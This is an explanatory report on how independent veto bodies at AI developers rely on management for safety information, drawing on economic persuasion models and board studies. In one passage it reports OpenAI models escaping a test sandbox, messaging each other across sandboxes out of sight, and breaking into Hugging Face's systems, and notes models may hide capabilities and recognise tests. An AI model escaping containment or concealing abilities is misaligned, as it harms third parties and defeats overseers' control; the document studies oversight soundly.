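# How Independent AI Safety Veto Bodies Depend on Information from Management

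## What is an AI safety veto body, and what must it know to use its veto?

Some companies that build advanced AI systems publish a safety policy, or safety framework, which sets rules for which dangers they will test a new model for and what they must do before they build or release it. A few of these companies have a veto body, which is a committee, board or trust, independent of management, that can refuse a release or a change to the safety policy. Management (the chief executive, the other executives and the people who report to them) runs the tests, drafts the proposals and writes the briefing papers, so a veto body mostly learns about a proposal from the people who want it to pass. This problem drew wide attention in November 2023, when OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, and complained that he had not been candid with them.

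### Safety policies and who changes them

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, describes the policy as a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. One part pairs levels of capability with precautions. For example, if a model could significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make biological weapons, Anthropic commits to maintaining filters on dangerous requests, limits on who may bypass them, and defences against theft of the model. OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework.

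These policies change often. Anthropic has issued nine versions in under three years, five of them between February and July 2026. Some versions add oversight and some take a promise away. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research. Part of the reasoning, according to one executive, was that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". (The company still promises to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when it has a highly capable model and a clear lead.)

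At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes. The officer, a staff member, implements the policy and makes judgment calls about its meaning. OpenAI (2025) explained in an update on its voluntary commitments that its internal Safety Advisory Group evaluates risks and safeguards and makes recommendations to leadership. There too, the analysis starts inside the company and goes up through management.

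Control over the text of a safety plan matters more now that a law holds developers to it. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that California's SB 53 requires a developer to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it, "changing it as needed". Johnston's group was accusing OpenAI of breaking its own plan at the time, so he had a motive to make the requirement sound easy to meet. But if he is roughly right, a developer can lawfully rewrite a rule it finds inconvenient, and the people who approve the change have a large say in what the state can later enforce.

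### Refusing, being consulted and appointing

A veto lets the body stop a release or a policy change by refusing it. A right to be consulted is much weaker, because the decision-maker has to ask for the body's opinion but can then go ahead regardless. A power to appoint directors affects proposals only indirectly, through the people who decide on them. A trust that dislikes a new safety policy can replace the directors who approved it, but by then the policy is in force.

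An information right, which is separate from all of these, is an enforceable entitlement to receive documents, question staff or inspect systems, not just to receive what management chooses to send. A body can hold a veto without an information right, or the reverse.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) is part of the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI's business. *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) reports that the SSC has four members and that its chair is Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which set terms for OpenAI's restructuring, the SSC has "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. It can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The Delaware Department of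 Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) also describes this power.

The SSC can veto releases. It is less clear whether it can veto every change to the written safety policy. Its approval right extends to safety "processes and practices", which sounds broad enough, but Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not said publicly how it interprets the scope. The Foundation's whole board, not the SSC, has the power to appoint the business's directors.

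Anthropic's board of directors approves or rejects changes to the company's safety policy, so it holds a veto over them. The board is only partly independent of management, because its members include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed for its public sale of shares. One of the two people who propose policy changes therefore also sits on the board that approves them.

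The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) is a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. Its main power is to elect and remove the directors who make up a majority of the board. On changes to the safety policy, it has only a right to be consulted. It has a veto in one case, which concerns Risk Reports, Anthropic's periodic assessments of how dangerous its models are. If the argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers already create, Anthropic needs the approval of both the board and the LTBT.

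A veto gives its holder some leverage for getting information, because the holder can withhold approval until it gets an answer. Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the SSC had formally requested a delay of models twice. Not For Private Gain quotes his further testimony that on many other occasions the committee's questions and requests for more data had delayed a model. This leverage only helps with things a committee knows to ask about.

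### What the body must know

When management proposes to loosen a rule, the veto body must approve or reject the proposal. To decide, it needs to know the exact change in wording, the reason for it, the evidence on risk, the company's record of compliance with the existing rule, and any disagreement among staff.

Small changes in wording can matter a lot. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote about which thieves its security standard had to keep out. The earlier text exempted only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text exempted any sophisticated insider and any state-compromised one. Anthropic (2026) calls this a minor revision in its public version log, and perhaps it was, but a director would have to see both footnotes side by side, not just a summary, to judge. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, reports that the board and LTBT approve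 a Risk Report when the decision is "partly based" on a comparison with other developers' risks. In the July 2026 text, the comparison has to play "a major role", which covers fewer cases.

Sometimes a company changes its safety policy by publishing a new document and leaving the old one as it was. OpenAI has not changed its Preparedness Framework since April 2025, but in May 2026 it published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain argues that the second document is a weaker version of the first, partly because it largely leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a critic's interpretation, and the older framework remains in effect. Still, a committee that asked only for edits to the Preparedness Framework would have received nothing.

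If the body knows the reason for a change, it can work out what evidence to ask for. Anthropic justified the footnote on insiders by arguing that few employees could steal a model, and that the weapons scenario it worried about involved large numbers of users getting past the filters. A security expert can check those claims. The argument for dropping the pause pledge was about competitors and strategy, and no laboratory test would settle it.

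The evidence on risk is mostly test results, which mean little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried to draw out the model's full ability. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for doing this, such as prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated the models. A director who saw only the scores could not have known whether a low score was due to the model's limits or to inadequate testing.

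The same disclosure shows why the compliance record matters. Anthropic's policy had required a round of evaluations every three months, and the company finished its latest round three days late. The new policy extended the interval to six months, on the ground that rushing makes the evaluations worse. The explanation is reasonable and the delay was small, but anyone voting on the longer interval would want to know about the missed deadline, which can be a sign of a badly designed rule or of a company that doesn't take its rules seriously.

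The body also needs to know whether staff disagree with a proposal and what they object to, even if it doesn't side with them. The people who run the tests often know which results they don't trust, and a proposal can reach a board as the company's settled view after a long argument that the board never hears about. For Risk Reports, Anthropic promises to send the board and the LTBT the internal feedback along with the decision, but its clause on changes to the safety policy itself contains no such promise.

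### Five ways the knowledge fails to arrive

The following case, including everything in the list below, is invented to help tell the failures apart. A developer must, under its own rules, spend six weeks testing whether each new model will help with biological weapons. Management asks the veto body to approve cutting this to two weeks, and the body votes on a Friday. Last year, one model gave dangerous help in week five of its tests.

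- Management omits the fact. The paper for the meeting covers the cost of the extra four weeks and never mentions what happened in week five.
- The fact arrives late. The body receives the week-five result on the Monday after the vote, when the next model is already on sale.
- Management slants the fact. The result is on page 40, as "one anomalous run", after a long account of eleven models that passed. Every sentence in the paper is true.
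- Management tells the body something false. The paper contains the sentence "no test has ever found a problem after week two", and its author knows better.
- Management doesn't have the fact either. In this variant nobody saw dangerous help in week five, because the testers never tried the line of questioning that would have drawn it out. The paper is honest, complete and wrong about the risk.

Information can reach a veto body late without any bad faith, because a company can build the delay into its procedures. Under version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic had to share a decision to deploy a model, and the report behind it, with the board and the LTBT "before moving forward". Under the July 2026 version, executives approve a Risk Report and then promptly share it and their decisions. The two rules are only roughly comparable, because Risk Reports come out every three to six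 months rather than with each model. But a trustee could now first see the full analysis of a model after its release, unless a regular LTBT briefing has already covered it.

Management may not know about a problem itself, as happened recently at OpenAI. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and had broken into the systems of at least one other company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, a team at OpenAI had noticed as early as May that agents in separate sandboxes were writing to each other on an improvised message board, but did not grasp the significance. OpenAI then took a week after the attack to realise that its own models were behind it. A committee that had read every internal file in May might have found a note about a curious message board, with nothing to mark it as a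 warning. There may also have been an omission, because the public doesn't know whether anyone told the SSC about OpenAI's earlier sandbox failures.

When management knows a relevant fact, the body needs to receive it intact and in time. A duty to disclose by a deadline addresses omission and lateness. A reader who had no part in writing management's paper can catch its slant, and first-hand checks make lying risky. None of this helps if management doesn't know the fact, because even full and prompt disclosure would give the body the same mistaken picture that management has. Somebody then has to find the fact out by running a new test or monitoring something that has gone unmonitored. For example, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of the models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations in the Hugging Face incident.

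Some of what the body needs to know may be impossible for anyone to find out for now. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that the company's models may have stronger hidden capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes. For such cases the body needs a rule for deciding without the facts, such as keeping an existing safeguard until someone makes a positive case for removing it.

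Omission and ignorance can also overlap. Managers who would rather not know whether a system is dangerous can decline to fund a test and then report, truthfully, that they have no evidence of danger. A veto body entitled only to existing documents can do little about this, because it would need the power to order the test.

### Independent and informed

Independence means having no stake in a decision, which doesn't ensure being informed about it. The California Attorney General's memorandum defines an independent director of OpenAI's business as someone who is not an employee or manager and has no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment. Because this test covers only a director's ties, someone could pass it without ever having read a safety evaluation.

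People inside AI companies often have information about risks but lack independence. Anthropic, for example, shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees. They know more about the dangers of its models than almost any outsider does, but they depend on the company for their pay and careers.

The SSC is independent on paper, and its chair, Kolter, has real technical expertise, but a professor of machine learning still has to find out what happened in a particular test of a particular model. When OpenAI set up the committee in its independent form in 2024, The Decoder reported that senior management would brief it on evaluations for major releases. The committee's members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the business. The committee's proceedings are confidential, so it is unclear how much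 its members know.

Anthropic requires external reviewers of its Risk Reports to have expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities and no financial interest in the company. The reviewers receive the report with cuts made only to comply with the law or protect the company's legal rights. However, Anthropic's own staff write the report. The reviewers can publish their disagreement, but they have no veto over a release.

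## Why does a veto weaken when the proposer controls the information?

Economists have studied this problem, in which one party has the right to decide but another knows more and wants a particular answer, since around 1980. They usually had salesmen, lobbyists or company divisions in mind. How much the decider loses depends mainly on whether it can check what it is told and on who chooses what gets investigated.

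### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over the decision. One pair they consider is a board of directors and its management.

In this model, an agent (here, management) looks for a project on behalf of a principal (here, the veto body). All the projects look alike at first, and at least one is so bad that neither party would pick blindly. Both can put in effort to learn what every project is worth. The agent succeeds with probability *E*<sub>a</sub> and the principal with probability *E*<sub>p</sub>. Their interests partly overlap. If the principal's favourite project would earn her *B*, the agent's favourite earns the principal α*B* on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1.

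An informed principal picks her own favourite, whatever the agent proposes. An uninformed principal can accept the proposal, which is worth α*B* on average, or do nothing, which is worth zero, so she accepts. Before the cost of her own effort, she can expect to earn

*E*<sub>p</sub>*B* + (1 − *E*<sub>p</sub>)*E*<sub>a</sub>α*B*.

The second term covers the cases where the agent has real authority, even though the principal signs the decision. Suppose the principal is informed 10% of the time and the agent 90%. Then the principal really decides in 10% of cases and the agent in 81%, and in the other 9% neither knows enough to act. In this model, the principal rubber-stamps the agent's proposals because that is the best she can do when she is uninformed, not because she is lazy or deferential.

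That result assumes that the agent's favourite project is never worse for the principal than doing nothing, which fits safety policy poorly. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would cost the principal money, and suppose that the agent can prove which one it is. An uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the agent has ruled that project out. A proposal to loosen a safety policy resembles the footnote's case more than the main model, because the change may do harm and a refusal leaves the old rule in force. So an uninformed veto body still has some power if it insists on proof and management can supply it.

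Aghion and Tirole also examine what keeps a principal uninformed. She may have too much to oversee, or the decision may be urgent, which leaves her less time to investigate before she approves. They remark that directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it. They also suggest, without modelling it, that an agent may gain by submitting late a project the principal would dislike. A part-time committee that first hears of a model a few days before its launch has both too much to oversee and too little time to investigate.

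One argument against the principal investigating more is that the agent then expects her to overrule him more often, so he puts in less effort. How much this matters for a veto body depends on what the effort was for. If managers spend less time looking for rules to loosen, the harm to safety is small, but if they run fewer tests it could be large. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with ones about embezzlement or tax evasion, where everybody knows in advance what counts as wrong and closer checking simply improves behaviour. Compliance with an existing safety rule is mostly like that. Whether a new rule is wise is a more open question, so closer checking could reduce managers' initiative there.

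### What management chooses to tell

The veto body is in the weakest position when management can claim anything at no cost and nobody can check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, model a sender who knows the value of some number, such as the size of a risk, and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver then takes an action that affects both of them. Crawford and Sobel show that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the number lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found errors in one of the proofs and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

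An invented example shows why the reports are so coarse. Suppose the safety of a proposed change is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The body wants to loosen the rule by that number, and management wants to loosen it by 0.1 more. If the body believed precise figures, management would add 0.1 to each, so the body can't believe them. Management can still credibly report whether the number is above or below 0.3. The body then loosens the rule by the average of the reported range, which is 0.65 if the number is above 0.3 and 0.15 if it is below. When the number is exactly 0.3, management wants 0.4, which is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65. It prefers 0.65 for any higher number and 0.15 for any lower one, so it has no reason to lie. If management wanted 0.25 more than the body did, no such cutoff would exist and its reports would be uninformative. Crawford and Sobel find,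 under some further assumptions, that the party receiving the reports does better as the two parties' interests converge.

Suppose management can withhold information but can't lie, because the body can verify whatever management shows it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, studies this as a sales encounter. A salesman has several pieces of data about his product and may report or conceal each one. He earns a commission, so he wants to sell as much as possible, and the buyer knows this. Milgrom proves that in equilibrium the salesman reveals everything relevant to the purchase, good or bad.

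Withholding a test result can reveal that it is bad. Suppose a safety test is scored from 1 to 10 and only management sees the score. Management would show a 10, so silence means the score is 9 or less. Management then gains by showing a 9 as well, then an 8, and so on down the scale. Only a 1 is not worth showing, so the body can treat silence as a score of 1. Milgrom credits essentially the same argument to Sanford Grossman, who published his version in 1981.

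Milgrom points out that his result assumes the buyer can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A veto body that can't verify this statement from management can't rely on suspicion in place of staff and auditors, because silence may just mean that management has nothing to report. Suppose 70 of 100 proposals are harmless, and management has conclusive evidence on half of the harmless ones and half of the harmful ones. It shows the evidence for 35 harmless proposals and keeps quiet about the other 65, of which 35 are harmless and 30 are harmful. A proposal presented without evidence is therefore still 54% likely to be harmless. A body that approves whenever harmlessness is more likely than not will approve all 65, including 15 that management knows to be harmful.

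A complete list of the tests the company has run, even without results, would restore much of the argument, because the body could see which results were missing. The list would not help with tests that management chose not to run.

Receiving more information than it can review can also weaken a veto body. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only some of the available data, say three items out of twelve. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the three most favourable items. The buyer correctly infers that the other nine are no better than the worst of these three, but never learns how bad they are. A committee with an hour to review a long evaluation report is in a similar position if management writes the summary.

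A chief executive may also tell a board less because it is strict. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive, who chooses how much to disclose. Disclosing more gets him better advice but also closer monitoring. He may be reluctant to inform an independent board because it is a tougher monitor. Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management can sometimes be the best choice.

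Aghion and Tirole reach a similar result with a different model. A subordinate whose interests are far from his superior's prefers to keep her uninformed, because she would use the information to overrule him. Both arguments count against trying to fix a veto body by making it more independent. Management has even less reason to be open with a body that has a veto but gives no advice management values. However, both models assume that disclosure is voluntary. An enforceable information right takes away part of the chief executive's choice, and only studies of real boards can show how large the effect is.

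### What management chooses to test

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) assumes conditions much more favorable to the decider. Nobody lies or conceals anything, and the persuader starts out knowing no more than the decider. The persuader's only advantage is that he chooses what to investigate.

"Bayesian Persuasion" gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full outcome. With no investigation, the judge acquits everybody. With a perfect investigation, she convicts the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of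 the 70 innocent ones. An incriminating result then means a 50% chance of guilt, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts 60 people. She does this even though she knows how he designed the investigation and reasons perfectly, because the evidence justifies each conviction by her standard.

Management at an AI company can similarly choose how long, broad and thorough its tests are. Every safe model will pass a short, superficial test, but so will many dangerous ones, and management can report the result honestly.

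The prosecutor must commit to a design in advance. Kamenica and Gentzkow argue that this assumption is often realistic, for example where the law requires disclosure, where an organisation has fixed procedures for gathering information, or where researchers must register a drug trial before they start it. A safety policy that lists the required tests is a commitment of this kind. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that the persuader may withhold some results without changing the outcome, as long as the decider knows the design and can verify whatever the persuader reports.

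### A worked example

This invented example applies Kamenica and Gentzkow's method to a veto body. Over the years, management proposes 100 changes that would loosen a safety policy. Forty are harmless and 60 are harmful, but at the start nobody knows which. The body approves a change when it is at least 50% likely to be harmless. Management wants every change approved. It chooses in advance which tests to run and reports the results truthfully, and the body knows which tests it chose.

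Suppose 40 of 100 proposed changes are harmless. Without any tests, the body refuses all 100 because each is only 40% likely to be harmless. With perfect tests, it approves the 40 harmless ones.

Management can do better with an imperfect test. Let every harmless change pass, along with a share *q* of the harmful ones. The body then sees 40 + 60*q* passes, and the probability that a change which passed is harmless is

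40 / (40 + 60*q*).

Suppose 40 of 100 proposed changes are harmless and 60 are harmful, and the body approves a change only if it is at least 50% likely to be harmless. Management picks a test that passes every harmless change and catches only a third of the harmful ones. The body then approves 80 changes, half of them harmful. No other test would get more approved, because the harmful approvals can't outnumber the harmless ones, and there are only 40 harmless changes.

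The body has gained nothing from this honest testing. It decides correctly in 60 cases, approving 40 harmless changes and refusing 20 harmful ones, but it would also be right in 60 cases if it refused every change unread.

A weak independent check may not reduce the share of harmful changes that get approved, because management can loosen its own tests to offset it. Suppose the body gets a check that catches a share *d* of harmful changes, whether or not they pass management's tests, and never raises a false alarm. If *q* is the share of harmful changes that pass management's tests, a harmful change gets past both with probability *q*(1 − *d*). The body will approve as long as this is no more than 2/3, so management, knowing about the check, raises *q* from 2/3 to (2/3)/(1 − *d*). With *d* = 1/4, that is 8/9. The check then catches a quarter of the harmful changes that pass the tests, and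 two thirds of all harmful changes still get approved. If management had left its tests unchanged, that share would have fallen to a half.

Management can keep compensating until *q* reaches 1, which happens at *d* = 1/3. Beyond that point, management can't loosen its tests any further because they already let everything through, so all the body's useful information comes from its own check. The share of harmful changes that pass is then 1 − *d*. For example, if the check catches 90% of them, 10% pass.

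A weak check is probably most useful when management can't plan around it, for instance because the veto body picks what to examine after the test plan is fixed.

If nobody can verify management's reports, management can claim whatever it likes. If some report led to approval, management would make that report for every proposal, harmful or not. The report would then carry no information, so the body would be left with the 40% it started from and would refuse everything. Had it started from 60%, it would approve everything, including the harmful changes.

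Management gains from making its tests verifiable, since approvals rise from 0 to 80 out of 100 cases, but the body still decides correctly in 60 of the 100 cases. Management's willingness to accept verification is therefore weak evidence that the body is getting the information it needs.

**A higher standard.** Now bring back truthful reports, leave out the check, and let the body demand 90% confidence that a change is harmless. The condition becomes

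40 / (40 + 60*q*) ≥ 0.9,

so 60*q* can be at most 4.44 and *q* at most 0.074. About 7% of harmful changes pass. Management still wants approvals, and the only way to get them is to run a much better test, so it does. All 40 harmless changes still pass too. To get the same result from an independent check at the 50% standard, the body would need one that caught 93% of harmful changes.

| Version of the example | Harmless changes approved | Harmful changes approved | Share of approvals that are harmful |
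|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect tests | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Management chooses the tests, 50% standard | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| The same, with a check that catches 25% | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| The same, with a check that catches 50% | 100% | 50% | 43% |
| The same, with a check that catches 90% | 100% | 10% | 13% |
| Management chooses the tests, no check, 75% standard | 100% | 22% | 25% |
| Management chooses the tests, no check, 90% standard | 100% | 7% | 10% |
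| Nobody can verify the reports, 50% standard | 0% | 0% | no approvals |

### How far a burden of proof can replace information

A veto body that demands more proof makes management do the investigating. Kamenica and Gentzkow mention the extreme case in a footnote. If the decision-maker can commit to the persuader's least-preferred outcome whenever any doubt remains, the persuader has to reveal everything. For a veto body, this would mean refusing every change that management hadn't proved harmless.

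A 90% standard can be credible. Suppose that approving a harmful change does damage *H* and refusing a harmless one does damage *R*. The body should then approve a change only when the probability that it is harmless is at least *H*/(*H* + *R*). This threshold is 50% when the two mistakes are equally bad, and 90% when approving a harmful change is nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one. For rules about biological weapons, a ratio of nine seems low.

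Holding out is harder if the veto body's members privately think 60% is good enough. Management will guess this and run a test that delivers 60%, expecting them to give in. A written rule that puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes loosening restrictions would help the body hold out.

Even a determined veto body may have no good test to rely on. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed changes are harmless, and the best available test passes all of them along with 20% of the harmful ones. A change that passes then has a 77% chance of being harmless, so a body that insists on 90% refuses everything, including the 40 harmless changes. That may be the right decision while the science is immature, but the body is refusing because it can't tell which changes are harmful, and management will fairly complain that no evidence could satisfy it.

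The reports also have to be reliable. Frechette (2017), in slides on a laboratory experiment, describes a set-up between full commitment and none. The sender announces a reporting plan but may revise it after learning the truth, and the receiver doesn't know whether the message comes from the plan or the revision. In the example, if management turns every report it can rewrite into a pass, the body can still rely on a pass at the 50% standard when management can rewrite up to two thirds of its reports. At the 90% standard, the limit is only about 7%. If management can rewrite one report in ten, a pass means at most an 87% chance of harmlessness, which is below the 90% standard, so the body has to refuse everything. A strict standard therefore makes verification more important, because without verification the body blocks good changes along with bad ones.

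The body's starting estimate of how many proposals are harmless may also come from management. Suppose management has convinced the body that 80% are harmless, when the true figure is 40%. A body that demands 90% confidence that a change is harmless will then accept a test that passes 44% of harmful changes, six times the share it would accept if it knew the true figure. A high standard therefore protects the body much less when management also supplies the starting estimate. Records of how past changes turned out would help the body check that estimate, and it could request them without any technical staff.

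### When several members vote

Kamenica and Gentzkow's judge decides alone. Extra information can't make a single rational decider worse off on average, since she could always ignore it. But when a group votes, *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) shows that a politician who designs the evidence can get a proposal passed and leave every voter worse off than if he had provided none, even when the voters' preferences are closely aligned.

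In a simple example with invented numbers, three committee members vote on a proposal under three equally likely circumstances. Each member gains 1 from the proposal in one circumstance, a different one for each member, and loses 1 in the other two. Without evidence, each expects to lose a third of a point, so all three vote no. The proposer then runs a study that always rules out one of the two circumstances that don't hold. Two members now have a 50% chance of gaining, which is just enough for them to vote yes. The proposal always passes two to one, and each member still loses a third of a point on average.

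A unanimity rule would have protected them, because three mutually exclusive circumstances can't all be 50% likely. This gives a veto body some reason to require more than a bare majority before it loosens a safety rule. But the members of a real safety committee probably disagree less than these three, and it is hard to guess how often management could find evidence that splits them so neatly.

### Where the models fit AI companies badly

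Crawford and Sobel, Grossman and Milgrom all assume that the sender has information the receiver lacks. In an AI company, management may be just as ignorant as the veto body. OpenAI's staff, for example, saw the agents' message board and missed its significance. Kamenica and Gentzkow let the persuader start out ignorant, but he can then find out as much as he likes. They defend this by defining the truth as the result of the most informative investigation available to him. By that definition, a harmless change in the worked example is one that passes the best test anybody can currently run. The figures leave out any danger that no existing test can detect, so the 7% is optimistic.

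The basic models also assume that the parties meet only once, but a veto body and management deal with each other for years. Repeated dealings can make management more honest, because a body that catches it hiding something will distrust its later proposals. But that only works if the hidden fact comes out, and a wrongly loosened safeguard may do no visible harm for a long time. Repeated dealings can also affect how the body uses its veto. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a superior may want a reputation for overruling her subordinates only in important matters. If a safety policy changes as often as Anthropic's, a body with that reputation could let through a series of small loosenings, each of which seemed too minor to veto.

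The worked example assumes that management cares only about approval, which isn't true of many real managers. Some want to avoid disasters as much as the body does, and a false statement can also damage their reputation or bring legal trouble. Kartik (2009), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, studies senders who can lie but are penalized for it. When nobody can verify the reports, shared goals and penalties for lying both leave the body better off than the example suggests. Shared goals help less when management designs the tests. Kamenica and Gentzkow find that closer interests can make the persuader's investigation more informative, but can also make it less informative because a sympathetic decider needs less convincing.

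Refusing is also difficult for members because it can delay a product, help a competitor and start a conflict with executives they will meet again next month. If members give these consequences enough weight, they will lower their standard for approval, perhaps without admitting it. If they come to treat a wrongful refusal as twice as bad as a harmful approval, they will approve any change that has more than a one-third chance of being harmless. In the worked example, each change is 40% likely to be harmless, so they would approve all 100 proposals and management wouldn't need to run any tests.

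## What does research on outside directors show?

Most evidence on how part-time outsiders judge the proposals of full-time insiders comes from studies of outside, or independent, directors on company boards. Boards can usually dismiss the chief executive, which is more power than most AI safety bodies have, yet they rarely vote against the chief executive. Directors may not know enough to object, but there are other possible reasons.

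### What happens in board meetings

Boards meet in private, so researchers have mostly had to infer what they do from public events such as dismissals and takeovers. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, used the minutes of eleven Israeli companies in which the government held a substantial stake. The minutes record what each person said at 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, covering one year per company between 2007 and 2009. Schwartz-Ziv classified every item by hand.

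The boards disagreed with the chief executive 2.5% of the time. They asked for further information or an update on 8% of the issues, and 99% of the time they were given only one option. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach still call them active monitors, because in 63% of meetings the directors at least once asked for information, took an initiative or declined to follow the chief executive.

In the working-paper version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011) report that boards requested information on 1% of issues at one company and 21% at another, the lowest and highest rates. They also describe two large companies whose boards had to approve expensive early-retirement plans. Both boards approved, but only the second knew much about its plan. At the first company, a director asked about costs, and the chief executive gave a single total without explaining what it included or assumed. The board approved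 the plan almost immediately. At the second, the chief executive gave a detailed breakdown, and the directors still asked which employees would qualify and whom the company would hire to replace them. They got the answers at the next meeting and then approved the plan.

Management can also keep a decision from the directors by reporting it to them instead of asking them to vote on it. One company in the sample had to replace a major strategic partner it had lost. The chief executive updated the board on his negotiations, chose the new partner himself and then told the directors. They voted only on the legal paperwork, two meetings later. A veto over changes to a safety policy has the same weakness if management can describe a change as an interpretation of the existing text.

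Directors don't always welcome disagreement among experts. At one company, people inside and outside the firm disagreed about assumptions that would dramatically alter its accounts, and the board faced a choice between two versions. The directors at first refused to choose and told the parties to agree on one. They took a position only after several months, when they had no other option. A safety committee that treated disagreeing evaluators this way would not learn what they disagree about and why, which is some of the most useful information it could get.

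In another case, a chief executive regularly reported operating figures to his board until they got so bad that he stopped. After many months the directors agreed among themselves that he was the wrong person for the job, and some of them told him so. He found another position, and the public announcement thanked him for his contribution. This board could notice that the figures had stopped because it had seen them before, but a body that has never received a particular report can't notice that it is missing.

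Eleven companies from one small country are weak evidence for general claims. Ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 a meeting. The minutes also leave out what directors and executives said to each other outside the meetings, and Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach couldn't tell how often directors received the information they had asked for.

### Why directors rarely object

China has much larger data sets, because since 2004 its listed companies have had to disclose when an independent director votes against a proposal or abstains, along with the director's name and reasons. In *Reputation Concerns of Independent Directors*, Jiang, Wan and Zhao (2016) collected every such case from 2004 to 2012, covering 859 proposals at 609 meetings. They estimate that dissent occurred in about 0.6% of all board meetings. Of these 859 proposals, 92% passed anyway. Independent directors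 were usually a minority on these boards, so they could not block a proposal on their own.

A low rate of dissent is hard to interpret. Suppose management drafts 100 proposals and drops the 20 it expects the board to refuse. The board then approves the remaining 80 and has the same perfect approval record as a board that would approve anything.

There is some evidence that this happens. In the Israeli minutes, directors often disagreed during the discussion and then voted together. Jiang and colleagues studied Chinese independent directors, who may serve two three-year terms and have more reason to please management in the first because they want to be reappointed. Among directors voting on the same proposal, those in their first term were less likely to object. The difference disappeared when Jiang and colleagues compared directors across different companies and proposals. They infer that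 managers hold back dubious proposals when the directors seem likely to object. Other differences between the companies could also explain the pattern, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

However, management has a reason to withdraw a bad proposal only if it expects the board to discover its flaws. A board that depends on management's papers will deter proposals whose flaws are clear from those papers, but not ones whose flaws appear only in a test result that the papers omit. So even if the withdrawal theory explains most of the missing "no" votes, these boards may still have lacked the information they needed.

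Some directors stay silent because objecting can have bad consequences for them. One Israeli board thought the proposed budget was far too large and told the chief executive to cut it. He said he regarded this as close to a vote of no confidence, and the board approved his budget. In China, 44.6% of the directors who dissented were reappointed, compared with 55.6% of colleagues who didn't. Jiang and colleagues also found that directors objected less if they had social ties to a company's leaders or ran companies themselves, and that lawyers objected most.

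Studies differ on whether dissent benefits directors later. Jiang and colleagues report that dissenters gained more seats on other boards and faced fewer regulatory sanctions. *Does independent directors’ monitoring affect reputation?*, another study of Chinese directors, finds that vigilant directors tend to lose directorships and get no long-run reward for their reputation.

*Directors' Incentives from Potential Penalties* (Ding, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence that incentives affect whether directors dissent. The study covers 878,193 proposals at 3,728 Chinese companies between 2004 and 2019, where the average rate of dissent was 0.27%. After regulators penalised a director for negligence at one company, former boardroom colleagues serving at other companies became about half a percentage point more likely to dissent. That increase roughly triples the average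 rate, and it lasted for five years.

Ding and colleagues compared these directors with others at the same company in the same quarter, who presumably received much the same board papers. The extra objections therefore probably came from greater willingness to object or more careful reading, rather than from better papers. Companies with at least one such director also became 0.8 percentage points less likely to receive a regulatory penalty themselves, from a baseline of 1.82%. If that estimate is right, the directors had been missing or tolerating real problems. A right to information wouldn't have fixed this alone, because directors must also be willing to use what they learn.

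### How much outside directors know

Ravina and Sapienza (2010), in *What Do Independent Directors Know?*, measured independent directors' knowledge by comparing their profits from trading their own company's shares with executives' profits. American directors and executives must report these trades. If executives know much more than independent directors, their trades should make much more money. The study covered trades from 1986 to 2003, including 196,211 by independent directors.

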